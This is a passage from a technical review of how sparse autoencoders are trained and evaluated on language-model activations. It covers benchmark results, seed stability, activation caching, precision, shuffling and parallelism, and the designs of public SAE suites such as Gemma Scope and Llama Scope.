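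The Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK and had 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the shortest with 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. The two had similar automated interpretability scores.

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, the rise in the model's prediction loss was comparable. A short prefix may also cause a new problem because it has too few latents for all the features. *Sparse but Wrong* cites earlier work showing that narrow SAEs mix correlated features, much as SAEs with too low an L0 do. The general latents in a Matryoshka SAE could therefore include parts of the specific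 features that often occur with them.

### Where the rankings reverse

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, used eight measures to compare seven recipes: ReLU, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka with BatchTopK. They trained more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

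Besides loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and absorption, the benchmark has four tests that change latents and check the effect:

- Unlearning suppresses biology latents and checks whether the model loses hazardous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge.
- RAVEL swaps latents between words to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.
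- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to predict profession, and removes gender latents to correct it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

On the widest Gemma SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. The order changed on other measures. Matryoshka did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. P-annealing had less absorption than Gated SAEs despite recovering less loss. ReLU SAEs, which recovered the least loss, did best on probing with a single latent when L0 was above 200.

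Width also had mixed effects. Wider dictionaries generally recovered more loss and had higher interpretability scores, but absorption got worse for every recipe, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also got worse for most of the other recipes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between measures when widening SAEs for vision models. In SAEBench, dictionaries of every width were trained on the same number of tokens, so the widest may have been furthest from convergence.

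Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also depended on the subject model. It did not appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on SCR and TPP, measures that a later study found unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP scores barely correlated with how well the SAEs had learned the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores fell during training when the test removed 50 or more latents.

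Matryoshka's advantage on absorption is harder to dismiss because the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is very large, although the audit did not cover this measure. RAVEL's overall score and the newer probing test were among the most repeatable measures. A difference of 0.004 to 0.008 on them was enough to separate two SAEs, compared with about 0.035 on the original single-latent probing test.

Small changes to a recipe are much harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. On many settings of the benchmark, including some for SCR, TPP and sparse probing, the best variant was different for each seed. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to keep using reconstruction error, even though it can favor the wrong latents.

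SAEs may score well even without training. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing the model's behavior.

### Do different seeds find the same latents?

If latents correspond to features of the subject model, another training run should find them again. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, and smaller sets with other recipes. The SAEs compared below all had 16,384 latents and were trained on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They matched latents between runs as Delisle and Tan did, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder vectors.

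| Recipe | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar L0, the recipes that reconstruct best are the least reproducible. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that adding a small L1 penalty to TopK made its most important latents recur across seeds. Raising k from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs also increased the share of latents that almost never recurred, from 5.3% to 11.8%.

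Latents can be reproducible without being correct, however. ReLU SAEs had the most reproducible latents here but did worse than every other recipe on absorption in SAEBench. Since absorption lowers the loss, runs with different seeds may all learn the same distorted latents.

The unstable latents also matter less than the stable ones. They tend to fire on rare surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable latents. As a group, they span nearly the same subspace in every run, so runs with different seeds seem to learn different directions within it. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

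Measuring stability also revealed a failure that interpretability scores did not. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated explanations could still score highly, but few latents recurred across runs. The study did not test Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested loss does not guarantee the same latents in each run, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

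### What the negative results imply for training

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on a safety-relevant probing task, and said it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Chanin cites two other studies from that year with similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when training data was scarce or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting or steering with the difference between two average activations.

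These results alone do not show that the training objective is wrong. A classifier learns from labels for the task, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations with few latents, so the classifier has an advantage on any concept that researchers can label. SAEs could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. But a good SAE should preserve the information that a classifier needs and keep it in a few latents. Training a classifier on the full reconstruction would help to distinguish two failures. If this classifier did badly, the SAE would have lost the information. If it did well but a classifier on a few latents did badly, the information would be spread over too many latents.

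*Sparse but Wrong* offers an explanation for the second kind of failure. If L0 is too low, steering with one latent pushes the model toward several features at once, including combinations that never occur in real text. Bussmann and colleagues likewise attribute absorption to the training objective, and say their results suggest that other problems with SAEs may have simple solutions. However, neither paper shows that its change would close the gap with supervised methods. *Sparse but Wrong* did not test steering at a higher L0, and the Matryoshka experiments mainly compared SAEs with other SAEs.

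Reading the active latents as a list of concepts may also be a problem. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, grouped words by how many active latents they shared, mainly using Gemma 3 270M and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The groups matched human categories slightly less well than groups based on the model's raw activations. Adding an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", also switched off some of the latents that were active for the noun alone. A TopK SAE that is already using all k latents can only activate a new one by switching off an old one.

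## Training on billions of activations: storage, shuffling and parallel hardware

The activations used to train an SAE take up thousands of times as much space as the text that produced them. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so at two bytes per number, each token's activation vector takes up 4,608 bytes. Eight billion tokens then fill about 37 terabytes (TB) for one site in one layer. The text, at about two bytes per token, would fit in 16 gigabytes (GB).

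*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) stored activations at four bytes per number. At 3,584 dimensions, Gemma 2 9B's activations for 8 billion tokens took about 110 TB per site. Activations for every layer and site of both models took about 19,000 TB.

### Storing activations or regenerating them

A team can save the activations to disk before training (caching), or run the subject model during training and discard each vector after use. The choice depends partly on how much computation the subject model needs compared with the SAE. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, while training an SAE takes about six per SAE parameter. Reaching the middle of Gemma 2 9B therefore takes about 9 billion operations per token. Training an SAE on the resulting vector takes 0.7 billion operations with 16,384 latents, 5.6 billion with 131,072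 and 45 billion with 1 million. Regenerating activations therefore accounts for most of the computation when training the narrowest SAE, but adds only a fifth to the computation for the widest.

Caching also saves money when several SAEs train on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Their cache let them try several sparsity levels at each site and retrain SAEs at will. They would favor regenerating activations if disks were too small or too slow, or if they knew all the settings in advance.

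For Llama Scope, a set of SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues regenerated activations instead of caching them, which let them train an SAE on a single A100 GPU. They estimate that caching would have required about 2 TB of storage and a read speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. However, 2 TB holds only about 240 million of Llama's 8,192-byte vectors, and storing 8 billion would take about 66 TB. The drawback of regenerating is that training SAEs of two widths at the same site means generating the same activations twice.

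The break-even point is easy to calculate. Suppose generating the activations for one run takes g hours, reading them from disk takes r hours, and building the cache takes c hours. Over R runs, caching is faster if

$$c+Rr<Rg,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R>\frac{c}{g-r}.$$

With g = 10, r = 1 and c = 12, caching is faster from the second run. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches for their open library, which trains cross-layer transcoders. Several machines can write separate parts of the cache at once, which lowers c, so caching saves time after fewer runs.

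A cache can also hold far fewer tokens than the total used in training. Koriagin and colleagues found that 160 million distinct tokens were enough for 128,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. At two bytes per number, the activations for those tokens take up about 1.3 TB.

### How precisely to store the numbers

Lieberum and colleagues stored 32-bit numbers, while He and colleagues used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart, so 1.003 rounds to 1. Values in fp16, another 16-bit format, are about 0.001 apart there but cover a much smaller range.

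Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, tested whether such rounding changes the latents an SAE learns. Yeung saved layer 6 activations from GPT-2 small for 20 million tokens in 32-bit precision and made compressed copies. Yeung then trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 32 on each copy, using the same seed and data order. A latent counted as retained if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of a latent in the new SAE.

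| Change | Latents retained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A millionth of the values moved by the smallest possible step | 70.5% |
| Stored as fp16 | 60.6% |
| Stored as bfloat16 | 55.6% |
| Stored in 4 bits, after standardizing each dimension | About 38% |
| New random seed, same data | 23.0% |
| Stored in 4 bits, with one scale per token | 15.6% |

In the second row, a change far too small to matter for any single activation still altered almost 30% of the latents. Because training is this sensitive, Yeung judges each format by whether it does less damage than changing the random seed. Only the simple 4-bit format in this table fails that test.

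That format fails because of the outlier dimensions described earlier. Suppose it can store whole numbers from −7 to 7, and the largest entry in a token's vector is 70. Each step then represents 10, so every entry between −5 and 5 becomes zero. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding gives ordinary dimensions their own scale, and the stored values take no more space.

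These changes barely affect reconstruction error. The fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.1355 with fp16 and 0.1361 with another 4-bit format, even though that format retained only 37.6% of the latents.

These results cover only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of the dictionary, and the main runs processed 33 million tokens. With ten times as much training, a run with a new seed retained 42.3% of latents, and fp16's advantage over a new seed shrank from a factor of 2.63 to 1.20. The effect of rounding on a run of several billion tokens is unknown.

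If the subject model already runs in bfloat16, storing its activations in that format loses no further precision. Running the model in bfloat16 made the forward pass 2.2 times as fast in Yeung's test. Draye and colleagues store activations as 8-bit integers with one scale per layer, then apply lossless compression. This reduced a cache for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B from about 20 TB to around 4 TB, but the 8-bit rounding introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error. Yeung's main 8-bit format standardizes each dimension first, so results from that format don't show how much the error in Draye's method matters.

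### Shuffling more data than fits in memory

The subject model produces activations in reading order. Tokens from the same passage share a topic, language and style, so their activations are correlated. A batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens may cover only four passages and give a much noisier gradient than 4,096 unrelated tokens.

Suppose each passage contributes c tokens to a batch of B, and the gradients of two tokens from the same passage have an average correlation of ρ. The batch is then worth about

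$$\frac{B}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With four passages of 1,024 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, a batch of 4,096 is worth about 79.

Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about 1 million. For Gemma 2 9B, a bucket takes up about 14 GB and holds roughly a thousand passages of 1,024 tokens. Each token then shares its batch with about four others from the same passage. In the example, this makes the batch equivalent to about 3,400 independent tokens, up from the unshuffled figure, so a perfect shuffle could add little within a batch. The team also guessed that it would not help much, but didn't test this systematically. Unlike with a perfect shuffle, about 240 batches in a row draw on the same thousand passages.

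He et al. used a buffer that mixes old and new activations. Llama generates activations to fill the buffer, and the SAE trains on them in random order. Once the SAE has used half of them, Llama generates replacements and the program reshuffles the buffer. Activations from one passage can therefore end up many batches apart without the full dataset being stored on disk.

Fully shuffling a dataset too large for memory takes two passes. The first sends each vector to a randomly chosen file, using enough files that each one fits in memory. The second loads each file and shuffles it. If the team saves the result, it reads and writes every vector twice, which makes about 440 TB of disk traffic for a 110 TB dataset. Anthropic had to build a distributed system to shuffle petabytes of data as it scaled its SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet.

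### Supplying many training runs from one cache

An SAE has only two layers and gets through its data quickly, so slow disks can leave the processors idle. With eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could train an SAE with 131,072 latents on a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, and the disks must deliver 1.3 GB per second if the activations come from Gemma 2 9B and are stored as four-byte numbers.

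Ten such runs would need 13 GB per second if each read the data separately. The team instead had all the SAEs for a site share a group of data servers. Each server reads its own part of the dataset and keeps a buffer of batches for the training runs to request, replacing the oldest batches with new ones. Each run tracks which batches it has used, so if it crashes or falls behind, it can collect the ones it missed when the servers go through the dataset again.

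As a result, SAEs in the same sweep may see different data, or the same data in a different order. Given how sensitive training was in Yeung's experiments, some of the differences between the SAEs' latents may come from the data order instead of the sparsity setting.

The first Gemma Scope project saved about 22 petabytes of activations and used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. It produced over 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting different sparsity levels. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes and trained over 1 trillion parameters.

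### Splitting an SAE across devices

A wide SAE may not fit on one device. With 1 million latents on a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, it has 8.6 billion parameters. Training also stores a gradient and Adam's two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes per number, the total is 137 GB, while a typical large GPU has 80 GB. According to the forum summary *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, Anthropic's earlier SAEs for small models ran on a single GPU, and the main difficulty in scaling up was building distributed infrastructure.

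Data parallelism is one of two basic ways to divide the work. Every device holds a full copy of the SAE and processes different tokens, so the devices must add up their gradients after each step. For an SAE with m latents trained on n-dimensional activations, each gradient has about 2nm entries.

In tensor parallelism, each device holds some of the latents and processes every token. It computes its latents' contribution to the reconstruction, and the devices add these contributions together. For a batch of B tokens with n-dimensional activations, each contribution has nB numbers. Each device then has the full reconstruction error and can update its own encoder and decoder vectors with almost no further communication.

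Data parallelism has to combine 2m/B times as many numbers across devices as tensor parallelism, where m is the number of latents and B is the number of tokens in a batch. For an SAE with 131,072 latents and batches of 4,096 tokens, that is 64 times as many. But tensor parallelism requires loading every token onto every device, which can take longer than the training step if the SAE is narrow. Lieberum and colleagues used as much data parallelism as possible for SAEs with 16,384 latents and as much tensor parallelism as possible for wider ones. They recommend splitting the tokens across devices only enough that loading a batch takes slightly less time than training on it.

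Gao and colleagues combined both methods for GPT-4, with 512-way sharding for their widest SAE. Their batches of 131,072 tokens helped because adding up gradients in data parallelism takes the same amount of work at any batch size. Two other standard techniques for large models were unsuitable because they need many layers to work well, and an SAE has few. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different devices, and fully sharded data parallelism collects each layer's weights from all devices just before using them.

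He et al. generated activations during training, so they also had to fit the subject model into memory. They put a full copy of Llama on every GPU but split the SAE's latents between the GPUs. Each GPU filled its own buffer with activations, and at each training step the GPUs exchanged samples from their buffers so that every part of the SAE received the whole batch. This arrangement suits the work because generating activations is slow but needs relatively little memory, while SAE training steps are fast but need a lot of memory for weights and gradients.

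### Finding the top k across devices

A JumpReLU SAE is easy to split across devices because each latent has its own threshold. A TopK SAE is harder to split because finding the k largest latents requires comparing latents across devices.

To find the overall top k, each device needs to send only its k largest pre-activations, because any latent in the overall top k must also be in the top k on its own device. With k = 32 and eight devices, that is 256 values per token, however wide the dictionary is.

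Gao and colleagues reduced this further with a "capacity factor of 2" per device. They don't define the term, but in mixture-of-experts models it usually means room for twice an even share. In the example, an even share of the 32 latents is four per device, so each device would send eight values, for a total of 64. The selection is wrong when more than eight of the top 32 latents are on one device. If the top latents are spread at random, about 0.5% of them are dropped, and slightly weaker latents from other devices replace them. The trade-off resembles that of the approximate top-k algorithms described earlier.

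BatchTopK has to find a cutoff across all the tokens in a batch and all the devices. The open library *Cross-Layer Coding* still recommends it for training transcoders whose latents are split between GPUs, and converts the trained transcoders to JumpReLU.

### Skipping the inactive latents

Standard SAE training code computes six matrix products of similar size. Two are the encoder and decoder passes, and the other four give the gradients for the decoder weights, the latent activations, the encoder weights and the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input. All six include every latent, even though only k latents are active on each token.

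Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip the inactive latents. One kernel multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, for the decoder's forward pass and both weight gradients. Another computes only selected entries of a product of two dense matrices, to get the gradients for the active latents. To compute the bias gradient, they sum the pre-activation gradients over the batch and multiply the result by the encoder weights once, instead of once per token.

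The encoder pass must still compute every latent's pre-activation, because the SAE needs all of them to select the largest. That leaves one of the six products at full size, so training can become at most about six times as fast. Gao and colleagues confirm that the encoder pass accounts for much of the remaining compute. At their largest widths, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs, though that comparison includes their other improvements.

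The kernels also save memory. With k = 32 and a batch of 131,072 tokens, the active latents' values and positions fit in about 25 megabytes. The pre-activations remain a problem because, for 16 million latents, they take up 4.4 TB at two bytes each, or 8.6 GB per device when split evenly between 512 devices.

Sparse multiplication is faster than dense multiplication only when very few latents are active, because GPUs are so efficient at dense multiplication. Draye and colleagues compared the two for the decoder of a cross-layer transcoder with 2,048-dimensional inputs. The sparse version became faster below about 20 active latents when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the input, 50 at 16 times and 100 at 32 times. Each threshold is less than 0.2% of the latents. Their JumpReLU transcoders start training with many more active latents, so CLT-Forge begins with dense multiplication and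 switches automatically once L0 is low enough. In a run on Llama 3.2 1B, L0 fell below 100 within the first third of training.

### Cross-layer transcoders and trillion-parameter models

Cross-layer transcoders need many more parameters because each latent has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. Draye and colleagues' transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Its encoders have about 2 billion parameters, but its decoders connect 136 pairs of layers and have about 18 billion. This makes the transcoder around 20 times as large as the language model. They split the latents across eight H100 GPUs and trained it on 300 million tokens in 17 hours.

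With dense multiplication, compute grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made this growth roughly linear with a variant of the GPT-4 team's sparse kernels. The number of parameters still grows quadratically, so they split the decoder weights across many devices and used as little data parallelism as possible.

Generating activations from very large subject models is a major engineering task in itself. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for running large language models efficiently, and ran the model only on existing text, which lets the model process many tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time.

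The program first copies activations to spare GPU memory, which is fast, because copying them straight from the GPU to disk would have stalled the model. One background process then moves them to ordinary memory, and another compresses them and writes them to disk. The second process also has to work out which document each vector came from, because SGLang merges short texts into one batch and splits long texts into pieces.

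A node of eight GPUs produced 14,000 activation vectors per second. Ten nodes collected 3 billion vectors in about six hours, filling 33 TB after compression. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken the same hardware almost a week. Google DeepMind's SAE, training on eight older chips, used 91,000 vectors per second, so supplying it would take six or seven of these nodes. Caching the vectors would let a team rent the large cluster for one night and then train SAEs on far fewer machines.

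## What the open suites chose: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and their successors

Few research groups can afford to train SAEs on every layer of a language model, so many rely on published collections. On July 31, 2024, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models. A Fudan University team followed in October with Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

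Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 2026. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token. Another Alibaba team described Qwen3-Instruct SAE in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* and planned to release the weights in the following months.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
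|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B |
| SAE sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All | All | All | All in 1.7B and 4B, nine in 8B |
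| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K, 128K | 16K to 1M | 32K to 128K | 16K, 65K (for 1.7B) |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK, then JumpReLU | JumpReLU, with a Matryoshka loss | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity control | L0 penalty, several values of λ | k = 50 | Target L0 from 10 to 150 | k = 50 or 100 | Target L0 of 80 or 160 (for 1.7B) |
| Against dead latents | Transpose initialization, rising λ | Transpose initialization, falling k | Transpose initialization, slower rise of λ | Auxiliary loss | Rising λ |
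| Training tokens | 4 to 16 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 9 billion available |

Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 also include transcoders, which make up a quarter of Llama Scope's 256 dictionaries.

### One recipe for every layer of Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer to support circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the model. Google DeepMind (2024) noted that earlier research had mainly studied tiny models or single layers of larger ones.

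Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU because it gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Reaching a chosen L0 with JumpReLU takes trial and error, but this matters less for a suite meant to offer several sparsity levels at each site, since the team could try a range of λ values and release the results.

The same settings also had to work everywhere, although the lengths of the activations differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The team divided the activations at each site by a constant C to give them a mean squared length of 1. Every run could then use the same learning rate (0.00007), window width (0.001) and batch size (4,096). After training, the team changed the parameters so that users could feed in raw activations:

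$$\theta'=C\theta,\qquad \mathbf{b}_e'=C\mathbf{b}_e-C\,W_e\mathbf{b}_d,\qquad \mathbf{b}_d'=C\mathbf{b}_d .$$

The encoder and decoder weights stay the same. If C is 100, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 5, and every latent activation becomes 100 times as large.

Gemma Scope trained its narrowest SAEs, with 16,384 latents, on 4 billion tokens and its widest, with 1 million, on 16 billion. The narrowest therefore had about 244,000 tokens per latent and the widest about 15,000, so comparisons across these widths also reflect differences in training. For cleaner comparisons, Gemma Scope includes a separate series trained at one middle layer in each of the 2B and 9B models, with matching values of λ and widths from 16,384 to 524,288.

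### Why Llama Scope lowered k during training

Zhengfu He and colleagues used TopK for Llama Scope because it let them set L0 in advance. But when they kept k at 50 from the start, some latents did not start firing until about a third of the way through training. They therefore began with k = 4,096, the number of dimensions in Llama's residual stream, and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of training steps.

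In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average latent is active on up to 12.5% of tokens when k is 4,096, but on only 0.15% when k is 50. TopK gives gradients only to the latents it selects, so starting with a high k trains far more of them before the limit falls to 50 per token. This k-annealing resembles gradually raising λ in SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

He et al. tested annealing on a residual-stream SAE at layer 15. With annealing, almost every latent fired at least once per million tokens throughout training. Without it, the SAE took longer to converge but reached the same error. They used no auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem.

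The starting length of the decoder vectors also depended on width. For m latents and n-dimensional activations, it was

$$\ell=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{m}},$$

which gives 0.5 for the narrower dictionaries and 0.25 for the wider ones. At initialization, about half the latents have positive pre-activations. With matching encoder and decoder vectors in random directions, each of these contributes on average ℓ²/n of the input. If all m/2 of them were active, their contributions would add up to the input itself.

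Llama Scope did not constrain the lengths of its decoder vectors, and its TopK step ranked latents by activation times decoder vector length. A comparison run with unit-length decoder vectors explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance. Llama Scope reports a suspected bug in that run, so the comparison is weak evidence for leaving the lengths unconstrained.

### Converting TopK to JumpReLU

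After training, He and colleagues folded the decoder lengths into the encoder and replaced TopK, which keeps the 50 strongest latents for each token, with a single threshold chosen so that 50 latents would be active per token on average. Whether a latent fires then depends only on its own activation instead of its rank among the others, so a token with 60 latents above the threshold keeps all 60. For the 32 narrower residual-stream SAEs, the conversion hardly changed L0 or reconstruction error.

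However, L0 can differ on text other than the training passages, which had at most 1,024 tokens. On passages of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the error on the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured an L0 of only 29 to 35 for six Llama Scope SAEs on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Passage length alone may not explain the low L0, because the L0 of Gemma Scope SAEs in the same test stayed within 20% of their labels.

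### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues kept most of the Gemma Scope recipe but replaced the ordinary L0 penalty with one that aims at a target:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\left(\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0-L_0^{\text{target}}\right)^2 .$$

Under this penalty, each additional active latent adds about 4λ times the relative excess over the target to the loss. When L0 is 25% too high, this equals λ, the same amount as under the ordinary penalty. The target loss proposed in 2024 divides by the square of the target, so for the same relative excess, an additional latent adds one-fifteenth as much at a target of 150 as at a target of 10. The new scaling removes this difference, which makes it easier to use one λ for every target.

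The suite has SAEs with L0 targets of 10 and 100 at every layer. At four depths in each model, it adds a larger set with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150 and widths up to 1 million. In the team's own tests on Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. A low L0 still has practical advantages, such as fewer latents to read for each token, so offering several values lets researchers choose one to suit the task.

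According to Google DeepMind (2025), the Matryoshka loss helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. Earlier work also found that it reduces feature absorption. McDougall and colleagues did not publish absorption scores or a comparison with SAEs trained without the Matryoshka loss, and they list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

The Matryoshka loss also helped the team build crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once, because the team could initialise a crosscoder from the first, more general latents of each single-layer SAE. Joining these sets produced many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. To avoid these, the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent it chose, ruled out the most similar latent in each later layer. It then lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps, much as He and colleagues lowered k.

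A frequency penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Gemma Scope had kept a cluster of such latents. The new SAEs must either split any dense signals these latents represented among several latents that fire less often, or leave them out.

For a few SAEs, the team added a short fine-tuning phase that also trained them to preserve the subject model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}+10^{-8}} .$$

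MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the SAE's output replaces the activations. Training treats α as a constant. α brings the two terms to the same size, so β = 1 gives them equal weight in any layer.

### How error varies by site and position

The hardest site to reconstruct differs between suites. In both Gemma suites, normalized error was similar for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but residual-stream SAEs raised the model's prediction loss the most. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because each attention or MLP block adds only a small part of the residual stream. If a block's output has a tenth of the stream's norm, a 20% error in that output is only a 2% error in the stream.

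In Llama Scope, however, residual-stream SAEs generally did best on both variance explained and prediction loss. The paper conjectures that many features build up over several layers, so a single block's output contains only a small part of each one.

In Qwen3-Instruct SAE, the attention SAEs harmed predictions most. They were also less stable across layers with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and the wider SAE for layer 2's attention output explained unusually little variance. The suites may disagree because they read the attention output at different points (Gemma Scope before the block's final matrix, Qwen3-Instruct SAE after it), because their subject models and recipes differ, or both.

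Llama Scope's figures for variance explained are higher than the usual formula would give, because Llama Scope divides the squared error by the squared length of the activations without first subtracting the mean. Suppose the mean activation has length 10, activations vary around it with a mean squared distance of 25, and the squared error is 4. The usual formula gives 1 − 4/25 = 84%, while Llama Scope's gives 1 − 4/(100 + 25) = 96.8%.

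Reconstruction error also varies with position in the passage. For the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it is close to zero on the first token and rises quickly over the next few. It levels off after about 100 tokens for attention, keeps rising more gradually for the residual stream, and peaks around the tenth token for MLP outputs. Among the subsets of the Pile that Lieberum and colleagues tested, the SAEs harmed predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the SAEs did worst on the proceedings because the training data was mostly English.

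### Independent measurements by layer

Delisle and Tan measured SAEs from several suites on the same Wikipedia text. The table includes the error outside the first principal component (PC1), the direction that tokens with massive activations often dominate.

| Suite and subject model | Layer | Width | L0 | Normalized error | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 131,072 | 49 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
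| | 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 0.175 | 0.272 |
| | 35 | 131,072 | 51 | 0.221 | 0.232 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 131,072 | 35 | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| | 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| | 27 | 131,072 | 32 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 0.050 | 0.106 |
| | 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 0.113 | 0.248 |
| | 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, extreme tokens removed | 7 | 65,536 | k = 50 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
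| | 18 | 65,536 | k = 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| | 30 | 65,536 | k = 50 | 0.284 | 0.308 |

On the usual measure, Gemma Scope 2 appears much better than Gemma Scope in the middle layer, with an error of 0.113 against 0.175. Outside PC1, the errors are much closer, at 0.248 and 0.272. The subject models also differ in size, so the remaining gap does not show that the newer recipe is better.

The middle layer has the highest error outside PC1 in both Gemma suites and in Qwen-Scope, but the lowest in Llama Scope. Llama Scope's errors are high partly because few of its latents were active in this test.

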